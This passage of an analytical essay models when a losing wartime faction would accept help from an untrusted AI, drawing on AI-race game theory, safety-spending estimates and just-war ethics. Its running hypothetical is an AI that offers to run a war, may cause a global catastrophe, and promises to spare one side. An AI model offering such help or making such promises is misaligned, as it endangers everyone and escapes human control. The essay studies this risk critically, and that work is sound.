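where x is the chance that a cautious country still gets there first against an accelerating rival. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.2, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 2.4. A shared cost of 2 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 3 lets them both hold back. The cost can therefore be much smaller than the prize. But mutual acceleration is stable too, however large the cost, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost anyway.

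Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, benefiting from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint becomes easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development yields more in the interim. With the numbers above, a shared cost of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, restraint can be sustained if a cautious country's payoff is 0.044 higher per round than it would be from accelerating alone. Countries that value the future can also deter each other by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. Neither mechanism does much to restrain a faction that expects to lose the war within a few months, since it may not exist in the later rounds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, likewise suggests that cumulative existential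 and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that neither state needs to be very sure the other will hold back, because a race is so much worse for both than mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs, ordered to fit their definition of a trust dilemma, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice when the probability that the rival does the same exceeds one in nine, so inspection could miss a good deal of cheating and still prevent a race. They expect inspection to be feasible because a superintelligence project would probably require huge data centres, which other states could see without intruding on military secrets. But an existing AI that offers to run a war may need no new data centre, so the rival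 might learn of the arrangement only when the offensive began.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example where trust fails. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would build the system, despite the danger to humanity. Their answer is for both governments to agree not to build it, but the example also shows how much risk a government may accept without such an agreement if its own survival is the only restraint.

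Their other objections to racing apply even if the AI stays under control. A rival might attack before the project was complete, and the few people in command of a superintelligence could use it against their own country. In a war that has already begun, the risk of provoking an attack adds little, but the risk of domination at home could restrain A. If A's people expected to lose another 0.1 through domination by their own leaders whenever the AI's help did not end in catastrophe, A's private threshold would fall from 33 to 25 per cent, though leaders who expected to dominate would not see this as a loss to themselves.

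A stronger claim appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post whose model gives both sides a payoff of zero if neither builds a superintelligence. Let winning be worth V, catastrophe cost D, and q be the chance that the winner loses control. A mutual pause is then stable once

q > V / (V + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 per cent. The payoff from losing does not affect this limit, because neither side loses while both pause.

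A losing faction has no such pause. If A refuses the AI's help and B does nothing new, the war continues and A expects to lose 0.4. Only an end to the fighting would give A something like the post's neutral outcome. If A could rely on a truce that left it with a loss of 0.25, half the loss from defeat, its private threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. That is half the original figure but still far above what outsiders would tolerate.

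### What safety is worth to people who ignore the future

Self-interest can also justify spending to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much the United States should spend if it gives no weight to future generations. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

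How much of that sum to spend depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent, ten years away. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Giving weight to future people equal in number to the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

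Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent and the effect of spending over a wide range. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The result holds across a wide range of guesses about how well safety spending works, but it depends heavily on those guesses, and there is no track record to base them on.

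Jones's estimate supports one half of Barnett's argument, that people who care only about themselves have strong reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. But it doesn't show that self-interested groups will take enough care, because the decision-maker in the model is an entire society that shares both the cost and the benefits of safety. Protection depends on total spending, so a smaller group gets less of it for the same amount per person. By Jones's formula, a group with a fifth of the United States' population, the same incomes and the same 1 per cent risk would spend nothing on its own. Its members would value their lives just as highly, but their money would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

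Jones himself sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do and thinks that, without intervention, some people could almost certainly be made better off without leaving anyone worse off. He also takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much consumption to give up for safety. Faction A would have to give up its best chance of avoiding defeat, which could be a far greater sacrifice than lost consumption.

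### What better information would change

Barnett's remedy works when the risk turns out to be high or very low. If research shows that the risk is above 33 per cent, A refuses for its own sake. If the risk is below 0.12 per cent, A accepts, and the expected loss to everyone alive falls. Between those limits, the conflict of interest remains even after the research. That range includes the 10 per cent risk in Katzke and Futerman's example, the 15 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' model, and the researchers' median estimates.

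Better information can make the outcome worse for outsiders. Suppose A fears a 50 per cent risk and refuses. Research then shows the risk is only 5 per cent, so A accepts, and the expected number of deaths outside A rises from zero to 396 million. A's new decision is better by its own standards, but its overestimate of the risk had been protecting everyone else.

Ignorance is still not a good safeguard, since A could just as easily underestimate the danger. Barnett's objection does identify real cases where there is no conflict of interest and the only fault is a bad estimate. But identifying a given case as one of these requires knowing roughly how large the risk is.

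Self-interest provides still less restraint if A expects to escape most of the harm. Let a catastrophe cost A 0.2 instead of 1, perhaps because A believes the AI's promise to spare its people. If A accepts, its expected loss is now

0.2r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.1r

Even if catastrophe is certain (r = 1), this comes to only 0.2, half of what A expects to lose by refusing. A therefore accepts at any probability of catastrophe, as it would for any catastrophe that costs it less than 0.4. Above that cost, A accepts only up to a maximum probability, which falls from 100 per cent to one third as the cost rises to 1.

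Abraham and colleagues mention that one country might "externalize" the risks of unaligned AGI better than another, but leave this out of their model, which assigns both countries the same loss. This difference could matter most for individual leaders, who may have a secure refuge that their citizens lack. Even without a refuge, a leader who discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year would count the death of everyone in A 19 years from now as a loss of less than 0.4, and would accept even if those deaths were certain.

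When a faction wrongly trusts an AI to spare it, defenders of self-interested restraint can reasonably reply that the faction has misjudged its own danger, and that evidence about how such systems behave could correct the mistake. They have no comparable reply when the faction has a real refuge or when its leaders care little about what happens after their time.

### What happens when one side holds back

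Roussel and colleagues find that both sides pause if C is high enough. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's cancellation effect, in which the size of the shared ruin does not affect when a player deploys. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Both models assume rational players who suffer fully in a catastrophe, but they differ in what a player achieves by holding back.

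In Tan's race, a player that holds back becomes the follower and faces the same risk from its rival's system, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it may still win, in which case no catastrophe occurs. Suppose one of two evenly matched states is racing in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1. If the other races too, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If it pauses, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and the risk falls to 12.3 per cent. Pausing therefore reduces the risk by 2.7 percentage points, but it also lowers the state's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 per cent. Pausing becomes worthwhile when C reaches about 8.9.

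Using Roussel and colleagues' own payoffs, Tan changes one assumption, so that a state that pauses while its rival races cannot win. The risk is 15 per cent whether the state pauses or not, so C drops out of the comparison and the state races however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the contest. Roussel and colleagues assume that the game ends when one side succeeds, so a careful winner makes the world safe, but they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system, which would make a lone pause less useful. Tan's assumption is too pessimistic if a cautious player has a real chance of winning. A laggard whose rival is racing is probably closer to Tan's case, because a side already behind has little chance of winning if it pauses.

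## The case that defeat can be as bad as catastrophe

A side that is already losing sacrifices little by taking risks, and the worse it expects defeat to be, the less it sacrifices. Some people therefore attribute a faction's willingness to accept an untrusted AI's help to its fear that its rival will massacre, enslave, or permanently subjugate it. On this view, the harm to outsiders has little to do with the decision, because a people facing extermination would take the same gamble even if it and its enemy were alone on Earth.

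The running example sets faction A's enmity, d, at 0.5. If d can vary, A's private threshold is

r* = 0.6d / (1 − 0.2d)

| How bad A finds defeat compared with losing everyone (d) | Highest risk A accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 53% |
| 1 | 75% |

At d = 1, defeat and catastrophe are equally bad, so A cares only about its chance of avoiding both. That chance is 20 per cent without the AI. An AI with a 70 per cent chance of killing everyone would raise it to 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8), so A would accept. At d = 0.1, A would refuse even if the risk were only 7 per cent.

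A faction could also fear its rival so much that it would rather everybody died. If A refuses help, its expected loss is 0.8d, which reaches 1 when d is 1.25. If d is any higher, A would accept help that was certain to kill everyone.

### What would have to happen after defeat

It is hard to get d close to 1 without mass killing. Suppose that defeat kills a share m of A's people and takes away a share x of the value of each survivor's life. Then

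d = m + (1 − m)x

If B killed 70 per cent of A's people and halved the value of the survivors' lives, d would be 0.85 and A's threshold would be 61 per cent. If B killed nobody, d would be 0.85 only if A's people found life under B's rule 85 per cent as bad as death. Some enslaved people might well find it that bad, but many defeated populations would not.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that people who want their country to win an AI race usually fear that an authoritarian state would use AGI to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and impose totalitarian control. They take this danger seriously, but note that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. If so, d is well below 1 even for a country that expects permanent subjection.

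Tan is more pessimistic about losing the AGI race, expecting the winner to end the loser's military, political and economic independence. Tan argues that states will rationally dismantle their safeguards when they see losing as infinitely bad. In the running example, A would ignore the danger at any d above 1.25. But a government would reason that way only if it thought subjection considerably worse than the death of its whole population.

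A also has to guess what B will do. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B would kill everyone in A, and otherwise expects a defeat only a tenth as bad, its d is 0.28 and its threshold is 18 per cent. Propaganda that convinced A's people that massacre was certain would raise the threshold to 75 per cent, even if B's intentions had not changed.

Even so, a faction does not need to fear massacre to take a serious risk. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the running example, A accepts a 10 per cent risk once d passes 0.16. Extreme fear can explain why a faction would run a risk of 50 or 70 per cent, but much milder fears are enough to take it far past the risk it would accept if it counted everyone's losses.

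### Enmity in a race for the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how enmity can increase danger when each side chooses how much risk to take. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

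A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals (the same as d in the running example). Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, all of them choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning gives it s, whereas a rival's victory gives it s(1 − e), so the difference is worth se. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

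εse/μ = ε/n

This gives s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, nobody cuts safety and the risk is zero.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75 per cent at e = 1, 50 per cent at e = 0.5, and zero at e = 0.25. (The 75 per cent figure matches A's private threshold at d = 1 only by coincidence.) At e = 1, recklessness doesn't improve either team's even chance of winning, but it cuts each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.125 because it makes the winner's AI so dangerous.

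Enmity does this damage only when skipping precautions helps a team win. When μ is large, capability matters much more than skipped precautions. If μ were 2 instead of 0.5, two teams would take no risk even at e = 1.

The zero at e = 0.25 also depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

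| Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A faction in a war usually has some idea of who is ahead, so the last column is probably closest to its situation. There the leader always wins, but the laggard's enmity determines how safe the leader can be without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety at 0.4, the laggard can overtake only by going below 0.2. Winning that way would give the laggard at most 0.2, which it also gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front. If e were 0.2, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

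Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. However, they model the most decisive kind of race, in which the team with the highest score wins however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how much a small lead matters and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The percentages above are therefore probably too high for a war in which luck plays a large part. The paper also finds that information about rivals can make states safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

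### Losing, but close enough to win

In the version of Armstrong's race where everyone's capability is known, the laggard threatens to take risks but never has to carry out the threat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also circulated as *International Races for Risky Technologies*, the laggard sometimes does gamble. The paper models two states deciding whether to deploy a powerful technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the laggard is highly hostile and fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the risk to both sides falls if it catches up.

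In the running example, too, a faction has less reason to gamble if it is likely to lose even with the AI's help. A accepts a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at d = 1 because the AI would cut its chance of defeat from 80 to 20 per cent. If the AI could cut that chance only to 75 per cent, A would accept no more than a 20 per cent risk at d = 1, and no more than 4 per cent at d = 0.5.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a dangerous technology safer can increase the danger when competitors are not yet using it. In the running example, A refuses an AI with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe when d is 0.5. If engineers reduced the risk to 30 per cent, A would accept, and the danger would rise from zero to 30 per cent. At d = 1, A would already be using the AI, so the same improvement would cut the danger from 40 to 30 per cent. Safety research is more likely to help outsiders when the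 faction is desperate enough to use the AI even without the improvement.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants for a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move forward one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

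The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. But when both players had moved safely in the previous round, the effect of race position was statistically significant only if the analysis controlled for players' first moves, and then barely (p = 0.048). The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, with players more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so.

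This experiment tentatively supports the idea that laggards gamble. But its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so it does not test whether laggards would gamble with other people's lives.

### Leaders who expect to die after defeat

A lost war can kill a leader and leave most of the population alive. Suppose that A's leader expects execution if B wins and cares only about survival. Then d is 1 for the leader, even if it is only 0.1 for the population. At a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, accepting the AI's help raises the leader's chance of survival from 20 to 40 per cent. It also raises the population's expected loss from 0.08 to 0.51, equivalent to an increase from 6.4 million deaths to about 41 million. The leader would accept the AI's help at any risk of catastrophe below 75 per cent, while the population would want to refuse it at any risk above 6 per cent.

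Political scientists have studied how such fears prolong ordinary wars. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) distinguishes leaders who stay in power after a war, those who lose power, and those who also suffer exile, prison or death. He finds that only leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship, are likely to lose power and face this further punishment whether their defeat is moderate or disastrous. Such a leader gains little personally from accepting a moderate defeat. Fighting on may not make the punishment much worse, and victory, even if unlikely, could prevent it.

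This is known as *gambling for resurrection*. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats it as a problem of getting leaders to act as their people wish when the leaders know much more about a foreign intervention than the public does. An untrusted AI could make this problem worse, because few people outside the leader's circle would know how dangerous it was. In the running example, a leader who privately believed the risk was 50 per cent could tell the population it was 5 per cent, which is just low enough for them to agree.

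The same incentive can arise in factions that are not states. Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, argues that civil-war leaders are more likely to be punished for performing poorly if their own side and their opponents blame them for the war. They therefore have reason to prolong a losing war in the hope of turning it around. A successor who did not share the blame might have less to fear from defeat and so be less willing to accept the AI's help, even if the population's prospects were the same. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, consider scapegoating as another way out for a leader who started a war.

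How leaders expect to leave office may matter as much as whether they expect to leave it. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders who expect an orderly departure, for example through an election, have much to lose from conflict and little to gain, and that the reverse is true for leaders who expect a coup or revolution.

None of these studies is about a gamble that could kill the leader along with everyone else, and the risk of dying should restrain many leaders. A president who would lose an election after the war, and who considers that a tenth as bad as dying, would refuse any risk above 6 per cent. A leader who could escape safely abroad might even refuse help that the population wanted. If B intended a massacre, d might be 1 for A's people and 0.1 for such a leader, and they would disagree about every risk between 6 and 75 per cent. Leaders' personal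 stakes can therefore explain some very reckless decisions, but only where defeat would be almost as bad for them as death.

### If the rival's victory harms bystanders

Even if A's fears are entirely correct, they do little to justify the risk to outsiders. Suppose that B would kill everyone in A, so that d is 1 for the whole population. Safe help from the AI would then spare the two sides a net 0.42 units instead of 0.12. The social threshold would rise only from 0.12 to 0.42 per cent, because a catastrophe would still kill a hundred times as many people as the massacre.

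A can make a much better case to the rest of the world if B's victory would harm bystanders too. If B's rule cost each of the 7.84 billion people outside the war 5 per cent of what death would cost them, their total loss would be 4.9 units, equivalent to 392 million deaths. With d back at 0.5, refusing the AI's help would now cost the world an expected

0.46 + 0.8 × 4.9 = 4.38

If A accepted and no catastrophe followed, the world's expected loss would be

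0.34 + 0.2 × 4.9 = 1.32

The social threshold is therefore

(4.38 − 1.32) / (100 − 1.32) ≈ 3.1 per cent

This is about 26 times the original limit. Other assumptions about B's rule give the following results:

| Loss to each bystander if B wins, compared with death | Social threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 33% |

Only a loss as large as the one in the last row would justify A's own limit. A rival that planned to enslave the world might do that much harm, but one that wanted only A's territory would not.

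The argument also depends on bystanders being better off if A wins. Discussing the moral case for racing to AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight can support a country's effort to win only if its victory would be much better for the world. Suppose each bystander would lose 5 per cent under B's rule and 3 per cent under A's. The social threshold then falls from 3.1 to 1.3 per cent. A is badly placed to judge this difference, since each side in a war tends to think its own victory would be better for everyone.

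Future generations strengthen A's case only if B's rule would last. With future births discounted at 0.1 per cent a year, a catastrophe costs 1,350 units. If B's rule cost every future person 5 per cent as well, the limit would be 3.0 per cent, almost the same as before. If B's rule harmed only people alive now, the limit would fall to 0.23 per cent, because future people would lose everything in a catastrophe and nothing from B's victory. (Whether A might have a moral right to defend itself by running a greater risk is a separate question.)

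### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

B can do lasting harm to the whole world only if victory gives it enough power. Those who fear losing an AI race often assume that the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain one.

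They argue that AI may improve gradually, so that no single step gives its owner a decisive lead. A state might dominate rivals whose systems were fifteen steps behind, but not rivals who were one step behind. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even a much better AI could not produce quickly if robotics advanced slowly. And a large lead may be hard to build, because catching up with the frontier can be easier than advancing it. For instance, a competitor can use the leader's system to train an imitation.

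Rivals could also take the lead away by force or theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would protect an AI company from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three. A state that feared domination could steal the leading system, sabotage its development or bomb the data centre.

An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, might still produce a huge lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, expect that speed to make loss of control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate anyone.

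Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these points as conclusive. AI could help companies improve their security, and states might be unwilling to attack each other's data centres. They modestly lower their estimate of what a state gains by racing alone, from 4 to 3 on an illustrative scale where mutual restraint is also worth 3. A state that expects its rival to hold back then has no reason to race. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

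These doubts weaken A's claim to be protecting the world. The 5 per cent loss to bystanders could represent a 10 per cent chance that B would dominate everyone and make their lives half as good. If that chance were only 2 per cent, the average loss would be 1 per cent, and the social threshold would fall from 3.1 to 0.7 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that losing the race would be much less bad if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because other countries could resist the winner together and perhaps catch up later.

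This may be less reassuring to A itself, since B could massacre the people it has just defeated without dominating the world. The laggard's other options could help A more. If sabotage reduced A's chance of defeat without the AI from 80 to 60 per cent, A's private threshold would fall from 75 to 50 per cent at d = 1, and from 33 to 22 per cent at d = 0.5.

A less decisive AI would also be less useful to A, but a desperate faction might enlist it even for a little help. If A expected defeat to mean extermination, and the AI could lower A's chance of defeat only from 80 to 70 per cent, A would still accept a one-in-three risk of killing everyone.

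## Whether a threatened community may impose the risk on outsiders

Most people accept that a community may care more about its own members than about strangers. It is less clear how far it may endanger strangers to save itself. Suppose that accepting the AI's help creates a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Faction A would spare itself losses equivalent to about 20 million deaths, but expose everyone else to an expected 396 million deaths. Someone who values all lives equally will call that wrong. To justify it, A would have to give an outsider no more than about a twentieth of the weight it gives a member. Much of the dispute over whether factions take "too much" risk is about whether so strong a preference is permissible.

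### Supreme emergency

The best-known defence of putting a community's survival first is in *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977). Walzer argues that an army may not normally attack innocent people, even to avoid defeat, but he makes an exception for a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Imminent defeat is not enough, though leaders often invoke it, because losing a province or paying an indemnity is very different from enslavement or massacre. Even in a supreme emergency, a community may not attack the innocent while it has other means of winning.

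Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. In June 1940 British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November bomber crews had orders to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 they were aiming at residential areas instead of docks or factories. The raids killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. At first the bombers could hardly have been more careful. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point.

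Walzer thinks Britain could justify this policy between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were its only offensive weapon against Germany. The justification lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had opened other ways to win. Most of the civilian deaths came after that, including those at Dresden in 1945.

Walzer doesn't think an individual may kill an innocent person to save his own life, and he admits he is unsure why a community may do more. He rejects the explanation that a community contains more people, because it would give large nations greater rights than small ones. He argues instead that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that one where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable". The innocent victims keep their rights, so leaders who override those rights still commit a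 crime, and Walzer expects them to bear the guilt.

Whether A qualifies under Walzer's standard depends on what kind of loss its d of 0.5 represents, a distinction the expected-loss calculation leaves out. If B would kill 40 million of A's people and leave the rest unharmed, the danger is clearly horrifying enough. If B would kill nobody but halve the value of everyone's life, A would qualify only if B's rule amounted to something like enslavement.

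A must also have run out of alternatives. It has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding defeat without the AI, and Walzer gives no figure for how small such a chance must be. He is clearer about settlements. American leaders defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a way to avoid a very destructive invasion of Japan. Walzer replies that they faced that choice only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and that they should have settled for less. By the same reasoning, A is not in a supreme emergency if it could prevent a massacre by giving up territory or removing its leaders.

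### Who else could claim the exemption

Many communities at war believe that they are doomed. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, a chapter on Walzer's argument, considers whether the supreme emergency exemption should apply neutrally, so that a society's enemies could claim it too. If so, B could claim it as soon as A's AI-assisted offensive began to succeed. If each side then ran an independent 5 per cent risk of human extinction, the combined risk would be 9.75 per cent. If twenty threatened communities took the same gamble over the years, humanity would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving all of them. Leaders who wrongly claimed a right to bomb cities could do terrible harm, but unlike extinction, it would leave people alive to restrain later leaders.

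Walzer tries to limit such claims by requiring a real danger. He recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric" and asks whether the threat would convince a detached observer. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends the doctrine as tightly limited and describes it as an exemption for nations fighting a just war, which would exclude an aggressor losing a war of conquest. But A would probably decide in secret, using its own estimates of B's intentions and the AI's danger, so a detached observer might learn of the decision too late to object.

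Lund also reports critics' complaint that the exemption contradicts Walzer's other positions, including his condemnation of terrorism by non-state groups. If a government may kill innocent people to save its nation, a rebel movement whose people face massacre can ask why it may not do the same. Walzer's reason for the exemption could cover a persecuted people without a state, since they too can be a political community with a way of life to preserve, but not a company facing bankruptcy or a political party about to lose office.

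Other just war theorists allow no exemption. Primoratz's *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* distinguishes those who regard the protection of civilians as absolute from those who would override it only in extreme circumstances. Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* takes the middle position that an emergency may justify exposing civilians to greater risk as a foreseen side effect, but never killing them deliberately.

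A's choice looks better than Britain's on this test. The British raids were meant to break civilian morale, whereas A gains nothing from a catastrophe and hopes to avoid one. But even unintended harm must be in proportion to the good the act achieves. At a 5 per cent risk, A causes about 19 expected deaths elsewhere for each death, or equivalent loss, that it spares itself. If B planned to kill everyone in A, the ratio would still be about nine to one.

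### Neutrals and the unborn

Most of the people A endangers belong to neither side. Walzer discusses two cases in which a country at war violated the rights of neutrals. In one, Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914. Its chancellor openly admitted that this was wrong, but pleaded necessity and promised to make amends after the war. Walzer rejects the plea because Germany was seeking a quick victory and its survival was not in danger.

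In the winter of 1939–40, Churchill wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop ships carrying iron ore to Germany. He argued that small nations must not restrain Britain when it was fighting for their freedom. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had been following the British plans, invaded Norway the next day. Walzer agrees that Norway had reason to fear a Nazi victory. But he thinks the Norwegians were entitled to judge that danger for themselves, and that the justice of Britain's cause gave it no right to kill them or risk their lives. Churchill's argument resembles A's claim that it must use the AI because B's victory would be a disaster for everyone.

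Yet Walzer accepts that a country in a supreme emergency may have to override neutral rights. He objects to the mining because Britain was not yet in one. He also holds that enemy civilians have the same immunity as other civilians. The doctrine can therefore cover harm to neutrals as well as to the people of B.

The scale of the harm is a much bigger problem for the argument. Walzer describes the British bombing as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", since it would kill a limited number of people, while the consequences of a Nazi victory seemed to have no limit. A's position is the reverse, because defeat can kill at most 80 million people and the AI could kill everyone.

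Walzer's reason for the exemption also counts against A. If the destruction of one people is unbearable, a catastrophe that destroys every people must be far worse. Imagine the world as 100 communities of A's size, and suppose that defeat would destroy A as a community. Accepting help at a 5 per cent risk lowers A's chance of destruction from 80 to 24 per cent. On average, this saves 0.56 communities and destroys 4.95 others. Even someone who cared only about the survival of communities, and ignored what defeat would do to B, would accept a risk of at most 0.6 per cent.

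Walzer refuses to base a nation's rights on arithmetic so that small nations will have the same claim to survive as large ones. A could cite this refusal in reply, but an equal claim gives A no reason to rank its own survival above that of 99 others.

The unborn are even harder to include. Walzer values political communities partly because their members pass on a way of life to their children. Britain could therefore say that it was bombing Germany for later generations, who would inherit a world without Nazi rule. If B intended extermination, A could say that it was protecting its own descendants, but not anyone else's. Other people's descendants would probably have been born if B had won, and would never be born if the AI killed everyone.

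### What international law allows

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), the court found that the destructive power of these weapons cannot be contained in space or time, that they could destroy all civilization, and that they seriously endanger future generations. It also recognised every state's right to survival, but could not fully reconcile that right with these dangers.

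In the key paragraph, 2E, the Court stated that using such weapons, or threatening to, "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not "conclude definitively" whether this "would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's "very survival" is at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt the paragraph.

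The seven judges who voted against the paragraph disagreed with each other. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which summarises the judges' views, Gilbert Guillaume thought a state may use nuclear weapons if it has no other means of survival. Stephen Schwebel protested that the Court had found no answer in the law to the most important question about force in our age. Judge Shahabuddeen, in his *Dissenting Opinion*, broadly accepted the first part of the paragraph but not the second. He was also one of three judges who voted against the Court's finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

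The judges in the majority also disagreed among themselves. Carl-August Fleischhauer thought nuclear weapons could be lawful as a last resort, but only within an extremely narrow margin. Bedjaoui wrote that it would be very rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's without hesitation. He also warned against reading the Court's uncertainty as permission.

The opinion offers little support to A and does not determine whether a 5 per cent risk is too much. Some governments had argued that nuclear war was so likely to escalate that no nuclear response could be proportionate. The Court declined to quantify that risk and told states only to bear it in mind. It confirmed that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons are used, but did not settle whether that law forbids weapons whose effects spread to neutral territory.

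A's case also differs from the one before the Court. A nuclear attack on a city is certain to kill people, whereas an AI might help A win without any unlawful killing. But some governments defended the use of small nuclear weapons against warships or remote bases, where few civilians would die, and A cannot limit an AI catastrophe in that way. The Court left its question open only for a state whose survival was at stake, so neither a rebel movement nor a state about to lose a province could easily rely on this.

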